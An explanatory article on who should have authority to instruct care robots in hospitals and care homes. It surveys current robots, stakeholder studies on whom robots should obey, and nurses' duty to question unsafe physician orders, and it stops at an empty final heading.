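# Role-based authority over robots in hospitals and care homes

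## Which robots work in hospitals and care homes, and who gives them instructions?

A care robot is a robot that works with or near patients or residents, for example by lifting, fetching, delivering, reminding, guiding exercise or keeping company. It may receive instructions from people in different roles: physicians, nurses, care workers, patients, residents, visitors and administrators. These people do not always want the same thing. Whose instruction the robot should follow depends on who has authority, meaning the recognised right to give a robot a particular instruction and have the robot act on it.

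On an ordinary hospital ward, a robot can receive different instructions from five people, all of them reasonable. Suppose a physician has ordered a 78-year-old woman, four days after a hip operation, to walk along the corridor with a wheeled robot whose two arms can steady patients and fetch things. When the robot reaches her bed, the nurse is worried by how pale she looks and tells it to wait. The patient tells it to leave. A visiting neighbour asks it for a glass of water without saying who the water is for. An administrator has also scheduled it to move equipment on another floor in 15 minutes.

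The closest real machine to the one in this scene is probably Alter-Ego, a 1.2-metre robot from the Italian Institute of Technology and the University of Pisa. The Maugeri hospital in Milan has been testing it since April 2026 in a department for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. According to CR Hoy's *Hospital en Milán prueba un robot para apoyar a los sanitarios* (2026), which carries an Agence France-Presse report, it can bring a patient a bottle of water, accompany a patient to a treatment room or stand in for a doctor working elsewhere. Patients enter their pain level on a screen on its chest, and the answer goes straight to the ward's nurses. In June an operator still drove it by remote control, but it was due to start running autonomously in July. Sky TG24's *I robot in corsia* (2026) reported the start of the clinical trial in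 August. A neurologist on the project said nobody had considered letting the robot give out pills.

### What an instruction can set in motion

Most other care robots do far less than Alter-Ego. They differ a good deal in what follows when someone gives them an instruction.

Delivery robots move objects when instructed. The best-documented product is Moxi, a 300-pound wheeled robot with one arm that carries specimens, supplies and medicines. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, told Proof News for *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* that nearly 100 Moxis had gone to more than 25 American hospital systems since 2019. Serve Robotics, which runs food-delivery robots, bought Diligent for $29 million in January 2026. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) described Relay robots carrying specimens, medications and equipment at a Florida hospital, and a new NEURA Robotics robot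 that hospitals lease for a monthly fee to move empty beds.

The benefit of these deliveries is less certain. The university hospital in Groningen uses robots to transport goods, mop floors and distribute medicine, but one of its radiologists told a panel in November 2026 that there was "no real proof that it works", as Mereu (2026) reported in *Can robots help hospitals treat ten times more patients?* Proof News contacted 14 hospitals that had adopted Moxi. Five confirmed that they still used it, and the others did not reply.

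Simple delivery robots need a person to load and unload them, which a fetching robot would do itself. In the German research project MuRoC, the Charité hospital in Berlin, a Fraunhofer institute and the company Pi4_robotics are adding a gripper arm, sensors and new software to a robot already in production. According to Müller's *So soll dieser Roboter künftig Pflegekräfte entlasten und Patienten unterhalten*, the robot, still in development, is meant to open doors, cupboards and drawers, check stocks by camera and bring missing supplies from the ward's store. This would also change what an instruction involves, because the nurse who loads the drawer today decides what leaves the cupboard, and nobody would stand there if the robot fetched the supplies. Humanoid robots are at an even earlier stage on the wards. Robotics 24/7's *Omakase Robotics completes Japan's first humanoid PoC at University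 of Tsukuba Hospital* (2026) covers a proof of concept in which a single model demonstrated several tasks.

The Hug, a transfer robot from the Japanese company FUJI, lifts a person from bed to wheelchair on instruction, or holds them standing while a carer adjusts their clothes. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* (Nguyen and Saito, 2025) lists it at ¥980,000 with a weight limit of 100 kilograms. In a report to the prefectural government (Gifu Prefecture's *介護ロボット導入効果報告書*), one care provider recorded using it for three or four toilet transfers a day for three residents, and for six to eight moves in and out of bed for another, with one carer doing work that had taken two. Older equipment is also still in use. Fukuoka Prefecture's *ノーリフティングケア 4年目の変化*, a care home's account of its equipment in 2025, lists one Hug, two ordinary floor lifts and a set of sliding boards. FUJI has also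 been preparing to sell the Hug in the United States, with full sales planned from fiscal 2026, according to a project report from AMED, Japan's agency for medical research.

Reminder robots and social robots both speak, and the same product often does both jobs. Chapit, which Nguyen and Saito list at ¥135,000, recognises more than 500 words, holds simple conversations and stores 200 monthly schedules, so a carer could set it to announce a pill or a meal. ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older adults, starts conversations itself and fits its reminders to the user's routine. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, note that ElliQ is used commercially and in the public sector, but as a consumer device that its maker does not intend for diagnosis or treatment. A reminder robot of this sort can tell someone that it is time for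 a tablet, but it leaves that person and the staff or family to make sure the tablet is taken.

A telepresence robot is a mobile screen and camera through which a distant person can see, speak and move about. Baptist Memorial Health Care, a hospital group in the American South, has used OhmniLabs telepresence robots since February 2024. According to the group's *Virtual nurses lighten the load*, a bedside nurse contacts a "virtual nurse" at a central site, who drives the robot to the patient's room and takes the medical history or goes through the discharge instructions. In the early days, an on-site nurse had to find the robot and bring it to the right room. The hospital reasonably saw this as a nuisance, but it meant that somebody on the ward had looked at the patient before the robot arrived.

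Rehabilitation robots move the patient's body as treatment. The VEMOTION robot, made by a Munich company, attaches to a hospital bed, tilts the patient towards standing and moves the legs through adapters at the knees. The pilot study *Safety and efficacy of add-on robotic therapy for early mobilization* used it with patients who still needed intensive or intermediate care. The SkyWalker, a walking frame with powered handles that help a person rise from a chair, is at an earlier stage. Mahdi, Buchner and colleagues (2026) enrolled seven rehabilitation patients in a trial of it, reported in *Robotic Rollator Assistance for Sit-to-Stand Transfers in Older Adults with Mobility Challenges*. One could not stand up and withdrew while getting used to the machine, and the other six, aged 70 to 84, completed the trial.

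The robots in routine use generally move things, speak, or carry a remote person's face and voice. The Hug does move people, but a carer controls it with buttons throughout. Ragusa and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review of 93 systems for remote care, 16 of which included a robot. Only four of the 93 had reached sustained use, and all four were software without a robot that analysed data or raised alerts and left any action to people. The review covers systems built around patient monitoring, so it does not cover Moxi or the Hug. Still, hospitals have used robots that decide for themselves when to take hold of a patient only in trials, if at all.

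### What each role may decide

Hospitals divided these decisions among the five people at the bedside long before robots arrived.

Physicians diagnose and prescribe. In the scene, the physician decides that walking is the right treatment and roughly how much the patient should walk. Some nurses and therapists can also prescribe some things, depending on the country, but the order for the walk is a medical decision and must come from someone authorized to make it. Nurses carry out orders and monitor the patient as they do, so they have real discretion over timing. If the order is for a walk this afternoon, the nurse doesn't have to start at three if the patient has gone pale. In care homes, care workers do most of the hands-on work, often with no physician in the building.

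The patient can consent to the walk or refuse it, because the order only permits the staff to offer it. If she does not meet the legal tests for capacity to make that particular decision, a surrogate, meaning a person the law entitles to decide for her, may do so. Sitting at the bedside does not make someone a surrogate. The neighbour in the scene has almost no authority over care. He can ask for a chair or for water for himself, but he cannot decide whether the patient should drink.

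Patients' choices can also limit the use of equipment indirectly. The provider in Gifu reported that it could not use the Hug, which lifts people from beds and wheelchairs, for residents who would have benefited from it but preferred to sleep on a futon on the floor. The residents kept their futons, and the report lists this limitation as a drawback of the robot.

Administrators decide what equipment the hospital buys, where it goes and what staff may do with it. Their policies sometimes govern bedside care. According to *Experimental investigation of a powered lifting assistance device*, nursing organisations in Britain and Australia have promoted "no lift" policies since the 1990s. Hospitals that adopt one expect nurses to use a transfer device instead of lifting patients by hand.

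Managers control the equipment, but that does not guarantee that staff will use it. At two hospitals near Seattle, management introduced Moxi and later removed it, in July 2024 and August 2025. The nurses Proof News interviewed had almost entirely stopped using the robot by the time the second hospital's managers wrote to staff that "utilization of the robots was not extensive". One nurse said they had used it mostly to send candy to other floors.

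Each role therefore has authority over particular decisions. The physician decides which treatment to offer, the patient decides whether to have it, and the administrator decides which floor the robot is on. Ranking the five roles from top to bottom would obscure most of this division of authority.

### Asking, starting, changing limits and stopping

The word "command" also runs together four acts that hospitals can, and partly do, keep apart.

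Staff can add a task to the robot's list by requesting it. At a university hospital in Dallas, they request Moxi deliveries at a kiosk on each nursing unit, according to UT Southwestern's *A fresh face with a different kind of "moxie"*. At Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, nurses could make requests by phone call or secure text, and the robot sent back a status update and an arrival time within five minutes. Such requests can be delayed or go unfulfilled without much harm.

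In Dallas, when the robot arrives, a nurse puts a portable heart monitor in one of its three locked drawers, then starts the task by sending the robot off. Patients and visitors cannot open the drawers. WHYY's *'I'm mesmerized'* describes a Delaware hospital where nurses use the same touchpad on Moxi's chest to order a task and to start it, and a staff badge opens the drawers at the destination. This arrangement is fine for delivering towels, but if the task were walking with a patient, whoever stood nearest the screen could begin the treatment.

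Changing a limit alters how far, how fast, how steeply or with how much force the robot may act. VEMOTION can tilt a patient up to 70 degrees, a maximum set by a designer or a protocol. Within that range, the angle depends on the patient's comfort, so the patient has a large influence on the setting. By contrast, no one on the ward should raise the Hug's 100-kilogram limit. Changing a limit calls for more care than starting the robot once, because the new limit can stay in force for every later run, including runs where the person who changed it is not present.

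An emergency stop only ends a robot's motion and does not give it a new task. The people who need it may have no other authority over the robot. A nurse in Tacoma told Proof News that a colleague was in a lift when the robot Moxi rolled in after her and wedged her into a corner. The colleague, who had not asked Moxi for anything, had to ride up to the robot's floor, wait for it to get out, and ride back down. The same could have happened to a visitor.

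At the bedside, the physician's order authorises a walk and sets its limits, but does not start it. The nurse is holding back the start. The patient is refusing the walk and wants the robot gone. The neighbour is asking for a task now, and the administrator is asking for one at a quarter past three. For the next minute, at least, the nurse and the patient are compatible, since neither wants the walk to happen. The disagreement comes afterwards, over who may start the walk again and whether the patient's refusal cancels it or only postpones it.

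### Why a movement is harder to take back than a disclosure

Hospitals have long experience of deciding who may open a patient's record, but that experience applies only partly to deciding who may give a robot a task. Although disclosed information cannot be called back, the harm from a wrongly opened record usually comes later, when somebody uses the information, and there may be time to notice, correct the entry or warn the patient. If a robot lets go of a woman with a four-day-old hip repair, she is injured before anyone can review the permission.

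Ragusa and colleagues draw the same contrast by comparing errors. Monitoring software can misjudge a patient's state, raise a false alarm or miss a decline. A robot acting on the same misjudgment may already have approached someone, handed over an object or taken part of their weight, so the harm can be physical as well as informational. Mereu quotes researchers at the University of Twente as saying that a robot that touches patients has to be "really, really safe", a higher standard than for one that serves dishes.

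A patient's condition can also change during a movement. She may be steady at the start of a walk and dizzy two minutes later, halfway down the corridor, so checking the nurse's authority at the start does very little to establish whether it is still safe to continue. Stopping the robot can also leave the patient in an unsafe position. If a Hug halts halfway through a transfer, the person is left between the bed and the chair. A patient on VEMOTION wears chest and seat belts and has both feet attached to the machine, so if the motors cut out, she is still upright and strapped in. For such robots, a stop has to include some way of bringing the person to a safe position, and probably someone nearby who knows how to do it.

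Even a delivery can have irreversible consequences. Nurses at one of the Seattle-area hospitals would not give Moxi blood samples because the robot got lost between floors. If a sample arrived late, they would have had to discard it and run the test again while a critically ill patient waited. The neighbour's request for a glass of water is the mildest on the ward, but it may be the most worrying. If he wants the water for himself, it hardly matters who authorised it, but if he gives it to the patient and she cannot swallow safely, she could choke because the robot followed a request from the person with the least authority in the room.

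## Whom do staff, residents and the public want a care robot to obey?

Researchers have asked care workers, nurses, older people, relatives and the readers of a robotics website whom a care robot should obey. Most respondents had to imagine the robot or had spent an hour or two with one. They disagreed, but much of the disagreement seems to come from asking about "the robot" in general. The answers are easier to reconcile when the question is about a specific task, such as handing out a meal or walking someone to therapy.

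### What caregivers want to check

The clearest support for a hierarchy comes from a very small study, *Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022). The fieldwork took place in August and September 2021 at a senior living community in the American Midwest, with 60 assisted-living apartments, where staff are available at all hours, and 85 independent-living apartments for people who need only light help. Seven caregivers took part, and five of them gave interviews. None of the five had encountered a robot except in films and other media, so they sketched one they would like and then commented on pictures of four real ones.

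All but one of the caregivers wanted the robot to follow a hierarchy of authority. One thought a nurse manager should program its priorities, as long as it also responded to caregivers' needs as they arose. She wanted a member of staff to double-check the food at mealtimes, because some residents are on low-salt diets and others need thickened liquids. Another wanted to be able to stop the robot when something went wrong and show it the correct way. A caregiver from the independent-living side remembered a resident saying she wanted somebody to kill her, and said a robot should not act on that.

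These demands leave room for the robot to obey residents too. One of the caregivers expected residents to tell the robot what to do as well. Residents already give instructions to staff. Stegner and Mutlu watched one hand a caregiver a bedtime list that included leaving the night light on, cleaning the catheter bag and closing the closet door.

Stegner and Mutlu's own design guideline is stricter than that. Under it, designers should make the robot check residents' requests with a caregiver before carrying them out. In their example, a resident with diabetes asks for candy. The robot tells her that it has to ask, and the caregiver decides, perhaps for future requests too. If the robot checked every request, residents would wait a lot, in a building where caregivers were already leaving people halfway through getting ready for bed to answer other calls. Elsewhere in the paper, Stegner and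 Mutlu suggest that the robot should ask only about requests outside the resident's prescribed care, which sounds more workable.

They interviewed no residents, relatives or managers, and worked in a single community. *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searched more widely and found less agreement among staff. It reviewed 15 studies, published from 2007 to 2023, of what nursing staff in long-term residential care want from robots. In two of the studies, staff argued that they should supervise the robots and have ultimate control, mainly to keep residents safe. In three others, staff were concerned about protecting residents' autonomy and dignity.

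The evidence for this split is weaker than it looks. One of the two studies favouring staff control is Stegner and Mutlu's, and the participants in the other were nursing and medical students. Stegner also led one of the three studies on the opposite side, which used a robot prototype to try out possible scenarios. The two views may also be compatible, since a nurse can worry about a resident's dignity and still want final authority over the robot. All 15 studies used convenience samples, meaning whoever was easy to recruit, and eight had fewer than ten participants.

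Six of the 15 studies included the suggestion of an emergency shut-off button to improve both autonomy and safety. People who disagree about whom a care robot should obey could probably still agree on including one.

### Older people, control and the off switch

In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who had just tried a humanoid robot called TIAGo. The participants, in Poznań, were 48 older people who attended day care units and 53 professional caregivers, some of them still students. They met the robot in groups of 12 to 20 for roughly 60 to 90 minutes, then rated a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

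| Statement about the older person's robot | Older people | Caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| The older person should have control over it | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| The older person should be able to switch it off in specific situations, such as friends' visits | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| It should turn itself back on after a set time, so that nobody forgets it | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| It may tell family or a caregiver about health problems | 4.7 | 4.4 |
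| Older adults are able to manage with the robot | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The differences on control and on the off switch were statistically significant, and Tobis and colleagues stress that older people rated both higher. But the caregivers' 4.2 out of 5 is still firm agreement. The older group also gave the higher average score on 28 of the questionnaire's 34 statements, including several unrelated to control, so part of the gap may exist only because they liked the robot more or were more inclined to agree. Respondents also never had to choose between the older person and a nurse, and could have given full marks to both.

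The remaining rows qualify older people's support for the off switch. They wanted to be able to switch the robot off, but they also wanted it to come back on by itself in case they forgot. They were happy for it to report on them, and they doubted that people their age could manage it. These wishes make sense together for a companion robot in a living room, but they would work badly in a hospital. If the patient with the new hip sends a walking robot away and it returns by itself after an hour, the automatic restart has overridden her refusal.

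### When a resident says no

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked what people would do about an actual refusal, which a questionnaire about control in general cannot show. They held interviews and focus groups with 23 people recruited through a Swiss nursing home (eight caregivers, five residents, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders). The discussions were about a robot that would remind residents of therapy appointments and accompany them there.

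All the groups accepted that a resident may decline therapy, even though it is good for them, and that the robot must then give way. All except the residents wanted the robot to try some persuasion first. One therapist explained, "We always try to motivate the residents at least twice", and doubted that a robot could recognise the nuances that humans use to judge when to give up. Therapists also wanted the robot to notify them of a refusal so that they could step in, which may mean that the resident has to refuse again.

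Opinion shifted when a resident might come to harm alone. Some residents wanted to return to their rooms by themselves after therapy. Not all residents wanted to give the robot orders, as one resident was reluctant to tell it where to go and another did not want to "burden" it too much. The caregivers objected to solo returns because some residents cannot judge the danger and staff may not be able to find them afterwards. "In this case, safety comes first", one caregiver said. This view was not a consensus. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then alert the staff, which works if a staff member is free to come.

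Skipping a therapy session is also a mild refusal, a long way from the forced medication that other researchers have tested in experiments.

An older and larger project found a similar division. For *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey* (2016), Bedaf, Draper and colleagues ran 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, Britain and France with 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 37 professional caregivers. The participants discussed Marie, a fictional 78-year-old with leg ulcers who ought to walk to the kitchen but sends her robot for water instead.

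Most of the older participants said that the user should always stay in control, even when other people disapprove of the decision. Informal carers agreed, except where the person had a cognitive impairment. Some professionals wanted further exceptions, usually for safety. But when the groups considered a robot that refused to fetch Marie's water so that she would get up, some older people and informal carers worried that she would go without and become dehydrated, which made safety a reason to obey her. People who say "safety first" may therefore want a robot to refuse a dangerous request but to obey when refusing would be dangerous.

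Bedaf and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were not always consistent. Older people who insisted on control also thought that anyone who had agreed to have the robot should put up with its nagging. One said, "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house".

Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, analysed the same focus groups' responses to a wider set of stories. In one, a 75-year-old called Louis falls about once a week and does not want his robot to alert his family each time. Professional carers were generally less willing than relatives to let the older person win such arguments. One carer would have told Louis that accepting the alerts was "the bare minimum" if he wanted support to stay at home.

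Draper and Sorell also noticed that people's answers varied with the job they imagined the robot having. Those who thought of it as a servant said it should do what the user told it. Those who thought of it as a health worker said it should not help Louis play online poker, because a visiting nurse would never suggest a game. This may be the most useful finding in these studies. In a person's own home, it is easy to see the robot as a servant. On a ward, where the hospital has bought it and nurses send it round, patients and staff would probably see it more as a colleague of the nurses and expect it to obey the patient less.

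### Alcohol, junk food and who owns the robot

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, tested the effect of ownership with a poll on the robotics website Robohub. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) gives the results from 325 responses. Respondents read about Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who tells her care robot to fetch her a drink even though her doctor has told her to stop drinking. They also read about Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old who has had a stroke and asks his robot for junk food against medical advice.

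More than three quarters of respondents said that the robot should comply at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if somebody else did. Almost half of those who answered "always" for a patient-owned robot switched to "never" for one owned by somebody else. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision. Ownership therefore probably influenced at least some people who didn't think it should.

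These respondents were self-selected readers of a robotics website, so their percentages do not represent the public, let alone patients. The difference between the two ownership conditions is more informative than the percentages in either one. However, Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) invited readers to vote just after quoting an argument from an earlier poll about driverless cars: "I bought the car. It should protect me." That quotation may have influenced their answers by prompting them to think about ownership.

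One commenter proposed a robot that would refuse once or twice and then obey. That is close to what the Swiss therapist described as normal practice with residents.

The same think tank's 2014 poll asked readers about bathing robots. Robohub's *Balance of privacy and control key to acceptance of robot bath assistants* (2014) reports that almost half preferred a robot that worked fully autonomously, with no person overseeing it, and another 39% were comfortable with giving it partial control. The main reason for choosing full autonomy was privacy, since many people dislike having a human caregiver in the room while they wash. These respondents were again volunteers from a robotics readership, but their preference contrasts with that of the Midwestern staff, who wanted a caregiver present at mealtimes as a safeguard.

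### From stated preferences to a ward

Whether people want staff or the resident to decide depends on the task. They want staff to decide when staff know something that the resident or the robot may not, such as who needs thickened drinks, or when a mistake could injure someone who cannot judge the risk. They want the resident to decide about her own time, her own room and whether to have a treatment. The same person can hold both views. The candy and whisky cases are hard because both sets of reasons apply, and these are the cases where opinions changed with details such as who had paid for the robot.

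People's stated preferences are weak evidence of what they would do. A caregiver might sensibly ask in an interview for the power to approve food, but when several residents are calling at once and a robot asks whether one may have a biscuit, the same caregiver might approve everything without looking or leave the request unanswered until the resident gives up. None of these studies observed staff in that position, counted how often residents switched a robot off, or recorded what staff did next. Staff can also ignore a robot, whoever it is meant to obey, as the nurses near Seattle did with Moxi.

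Nearly all of this evidence comes from care homes and private homes. Interviews with critical care nurses are closer to hospital work, but they are more about who is responsible for harm than whom a robot should obey. The studies also include very little from residents with dementia, whose refusals staff are probably most likely to overrule. Bedaf and colleagues recruited only older people without cognitive decline, and Stegner and Mutlu interviewed no residents.

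## When must a nurse question a physician's order?

A nurse must question a physician's order when there is good reason to think it is a mistake or would harm the patient. Physicians outrank nurses on most medical decisions, but a nurse's job includes checking physicians' orders and refusing to carry out any that look dangerous. Disagreement alone is not enough, so a nurse who would have picked a different painkiller still gives the one the physician ordered.

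### A tenfold dose, step by step

Suppose the physician wants the woman with the new hip to have 2.5 milligrams of morphine by injection. But the order is missing the decimal point and reads 25 milligrams, a dose that could stop her breathing.

The nurse starts by checking whether the order could be right. Someone who has taken strong opioids for years may need a dose that would kill another patient, so he looks at the patient's drug history and the usual range, and perhaps asks the pharmacist. He finds nothing to explain the 25 milligrams. He rings the physician who wrote the order, reads out the dose and asks whether she meant 2.5. Most such calls probably end with a quick correction. He still waits for her to change the order, because he has no authority to prescribe the smaller dose himself, even if it seems obviously right.

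But suppose the physician is in a hurry and tells the nurse to give the dose as written. The nurse now has to say exactly what worries him: the dose is ten times what he would expect, and the patient may stop breathing. Hospitals teach scripts for this situation, and *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (Hur, Choi and Jung, 2025) describes two. Under the two-challenge rule, a member of staff whose first concern gets no response raises it again, assertively. CUS stands for "concerned", "uncomfortable" and "safety issue", three terms that nurses can use to make a warning progressively stronger.

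If the physician still insists, the nurse tells her that he will not give the injection. The patient is still in pain, so the nurse has to keep monitoring the patient and press the physician for a dose that he can safely give. How long he can keep refusing depends on the drug. For example, delaying an antibiotic for a severe infection might do more harm than giving a slightly unusual dose.

He then goes up the chain of command, the ordered list of people a clinician contacts about an unresolved concern over care. It might run from the nurse in charge of the shift to the nursing supervisor, then a more senior physician, and finally the hospital's medical director. Passing a disagreement to someone with the authority to settle it is called escalation. If someone on the list does not answer the phone, he tries the next person.

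Nurses' objections can fail to stop an unsafe order if the hospital has no clear list of people to call. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at a 691-bed hospital in the north-eastern United States. A cardiologist prescribed dofetilide, a heart drug, to a patient whose heart tracing showed that it was unsafe. The nurses and pharmacists knew this and objected emphatically, but the cardiologist insisted. The patient received the drug and then developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. The hospital's review team concluded that the root cause was the lack of a precise way for nurses to escalate their concerns in real time. The hospital then drew up a list of people bedside staff could call, with their phone numbers.

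At each step, the nurse with the morphine order writes down the time of each call, the dose, his concern and what each person answered. The next shift can then see why the injection is late, and the hospital can trace the error. The record also protects him, so he has a reason to slant it in his favor. In *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*, a 2024 interview study, nurses documented orders carefully to protect themselves legally but tended to conceal the ones they had carried out wrongly. They usually double-checked orders, often in pairs, but on busy wards they sometimes skipped the check and followed routine.

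### Why "I was told to" is a weak defence

Professional codes hold nurses answerable for what they do, whoever ordered it. Under the fourth provision of the *Code of Ethics for Nurses* (2025) from the American Nurses Association (ANA), nurses "have authority over nursing practice and are responsible and accountable for their practice". The third provision, as quoted in the insurer NSO's summary, *Breaking Down the ANA Code of Ethics for Nurses*, says that a nurse advocates for the "rights, health, and safety" of patients. Neither sentence makes an exception for a nurse who was following orders.

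The British equivalent is the Nursing and Midwifery Council's code. The 2018 version requires nurses to act without delay if they believe patient safety is at risk, and to escalate the concern if necessary. The council controls the register of nurses, so a nurse who seriously breaches the code can lose the right to practise.

The leading American case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Supreme Court of Illinois decided in 1965. In November 1960 an 18-year-old broke his leg in a college football game, and the doctor on emergency call put it in a plaster cast. The patient's toes swelled, darkened and eventually went cold. Over the next three days the doctor cut into the cast and then split it with a saw, cutting the leg on both sides. Nurses saw blood and seepage, and one witness said the stench in the room was the worst he had smelled since the Second World War.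 The patient stayed another 11 days before moving to a hospital in St Louis, where surgeons tried to save the leg but eventually amputated it below the knee.

The hospital argued that it had no power to command a physician and was not liable for a nurse who was "but executing the orders of the patient's physician". Even this defence had an exception for orders so obviously negligent that any reasonable person would expect substantial injury.

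The Supreme Court of Illinois upheld the verdict against the hospital. It said the jury could reasonably have concluded that the nurses checked the patient's circulation too seldom and that skilled nurses would have recognised the danger promptly. At that point, the court held, the nurses had a legal duty to tell the patient's doctor and, if he did nothing, to alert the hospital's management, a sequence known as the chain of command. The jury had set damages at $150,000, of which the hospital had to pay $110,000 because the doctor had already settled for $40,000.

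The nurses were at fault for not watching the patient closely enough and not escalating the problem. The opinion does not mention any harmful order that they carried out, so the duty covers more than refusing an order such as an overdose. The hospital had to pay, not the nurses personally. The court would also have upheld the verdict on the ground that the hospital had not required the doctor to consult a specialist.

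American courts disagree about a nurse's duty to question a physician's order. *When Doctrines Collide*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, finds that some courts just decide that the hospital is not liable. Others recognise a duty to speak up in certain circumstances and hold the hospital responsible as the nurse's employer. The article argues that these courts have created a confusing array of specific duties that are too ambiguous to guide nurses. A list of people to call would be more useful to a nurse who doubts an order.

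### Two experiments with an overdose by telephone

Two American experiments tested whether nurses follow the codes. The first, by Charles Hofling and colleagues, was published in 1966. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The drug was not on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone order.

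Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the capsules. The capsules were a harmless placebo, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient received one. The researchers also described the situation to 33 student and graduate nurses at another hospital, and 31 of them said they would refuse. This second group were different people with nothing at stake, so the comparison does not measure how far nurses misjudge themselves, but it does show that a nurse's prediction that she or he would refuse deserves little trust.

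In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was too high, and the others said they had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. Those who had not noticed were not deferring to the doctor about the overdose, although the doctor's title and hurry may have discouraged them from checking the label again. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when nurses refused, so a telephone order probably seemed normal.

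Rank and Jacobson repeated the idea in 1977 with 18 nurses and got almost the opposite result.

| | Hofling and colleagues (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A "Dr Smith" nobody had met | Someone using the name of a real physician known to the nurses |
| Drug | Astroten, invented for the study | Valium, which the nurses knew |
| Colleagues | Apparently nobody at hand to ask | Nurses could consult freely |
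| Ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Because Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, their experiment cannot show which one mattered. The physician's name seems the least likely explanation, since nurses should have found a doctor they knew easier to obey than a stranger, although perhaps also easier to ring back. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does can refuse without relying on the label, and one who mentions the order to a colleague has to say the dose aloud. Nurses may also have become less deferential in the eleven years between the studies. Both samples are tiny, but together they do not support the popular idea that nurses will do anything a doctor says.

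More recent simulations fall between the two extremes. Simply Psychology reports one by Delaloye and colleagues (2020), in which an actor playing a senior physician gave a wrong drug order to 48 teams resuscitating a simulated child. Half the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow the order when the actor behaved more hierarchically and when team members challenged it poorly.

### How often staff speak up, and what stops them

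In the English health service's staff survey of autumn 2025, 71.1% of respondents said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, notes that the other 28.9% represent more than 200,000 employees. The survey drew 766,285 responses, but only 49% of those invited took part, according to Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure staffing levels wellbeing and engagement*. Respondents were also answering a hypothetical question about how they would feel, much as the 33 nurses in Hofling's comparison group answered a hypothetical question.

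To observe behaviour directly, researchers mostly have to stage an emergency. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021), trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics assisted a "senior physician" who kept trying and failing to put a breathing tube into a mannequin. The physician was an actor chosen partly for his authoritative appearance. The students had practised speaking up in class about two weeks earlier. Of the 59 students, 38 challenged him directly and 21 did not. Questions and suggestions did not count as direct challenges, because a senior doctor can easily brush them aside.

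That scoring may be too strict. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, a 2024 study of simulated births, an obstetrician made errors of judgment or behaved unprofessionally at five scripted moments. Junior team members mainly challenged the obstetrician indirectly, rather than with the blunt sentences that courses teach. One reason, as the title suggests, is that the patient can hear a safety issue announced at the bedside. A tactful question may well work with a colleague who is listening, but the cardiologist who insisted on dofetilide would hardly have noticed one.

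Fear is the most familiar reason nurses stay silent. *The Role of Nurse Managers in Promoting Psychological Safety*, a 2026 review, lists rigid hierarchies, intimidation, fear of punishment and lack of feedback among the factors that make nurses less willing to speak up. In a 2024 survey of 445 American hospitals, only 64% of respondents said that staff who make mistakes are treated fairly, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*.

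In *The ideal-reality gap*, an interview study from 2026, nurse managers give less dramatic reasons why nurses do not speak up effectively. Some nurses do not recognise the hazard, which was also true of about half of Hofling's 21 nurses. Others express themselves unclearly, or expect to have to fix any problem they raise. That expectation is rational on a short-staffed ward, and assertiveness training will not remove it.

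Other nurses do not know whom to call. Sur and colleagues surveyed staff after their hospital introduced its phone list, and 89 of the 128 respondents had at some point worried that a clinician's actions could harm a patient. Of those 89, 48 had hesitated because they did not know whom to contact beyond the clinician and their own supervisor. They included both newcomers and people who had worked there for more than eight years. Only about 9% of those invited replied, and nurses with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, so the proportions could be very different for the hospital as a whole.

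The evidence that scripts help is poor. Sur and colleagues cite five reviews of communication training, none of which found that it worked consistently. Hur and colleagues compared two ways of teaching the two-challenge rule and CUS to 36 new nurses in South Korea. Half practised in virtual reality and half had a lecture, a video and a discussion. The virtual reality group had better attitudes to working with physicians after the training, but six weeks later the two groups reported similar numbers of errors and near misses. Because both groups learned the same scripts, the trial cannot show whether using scripts is better than using none, and 18 nurses per group is too few to detect anything but a large effect on errors.

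A phone list seems a more promising remedy because it gives the nurse somebody else to call when the physician will not listen, though it is largely untested. Thirty-four respondents said they had used the new list, but Sur and colleagues had no record of the calls or of what happened to the patients. At least a year after the list was introduced, nearly half of the respondents were unsure how to use it. The phone numbers were on the supervisors' copies but missing from those at the nursing stations. Two respondents still worried about retaliation.

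### What happens to the check when a robot takes the order

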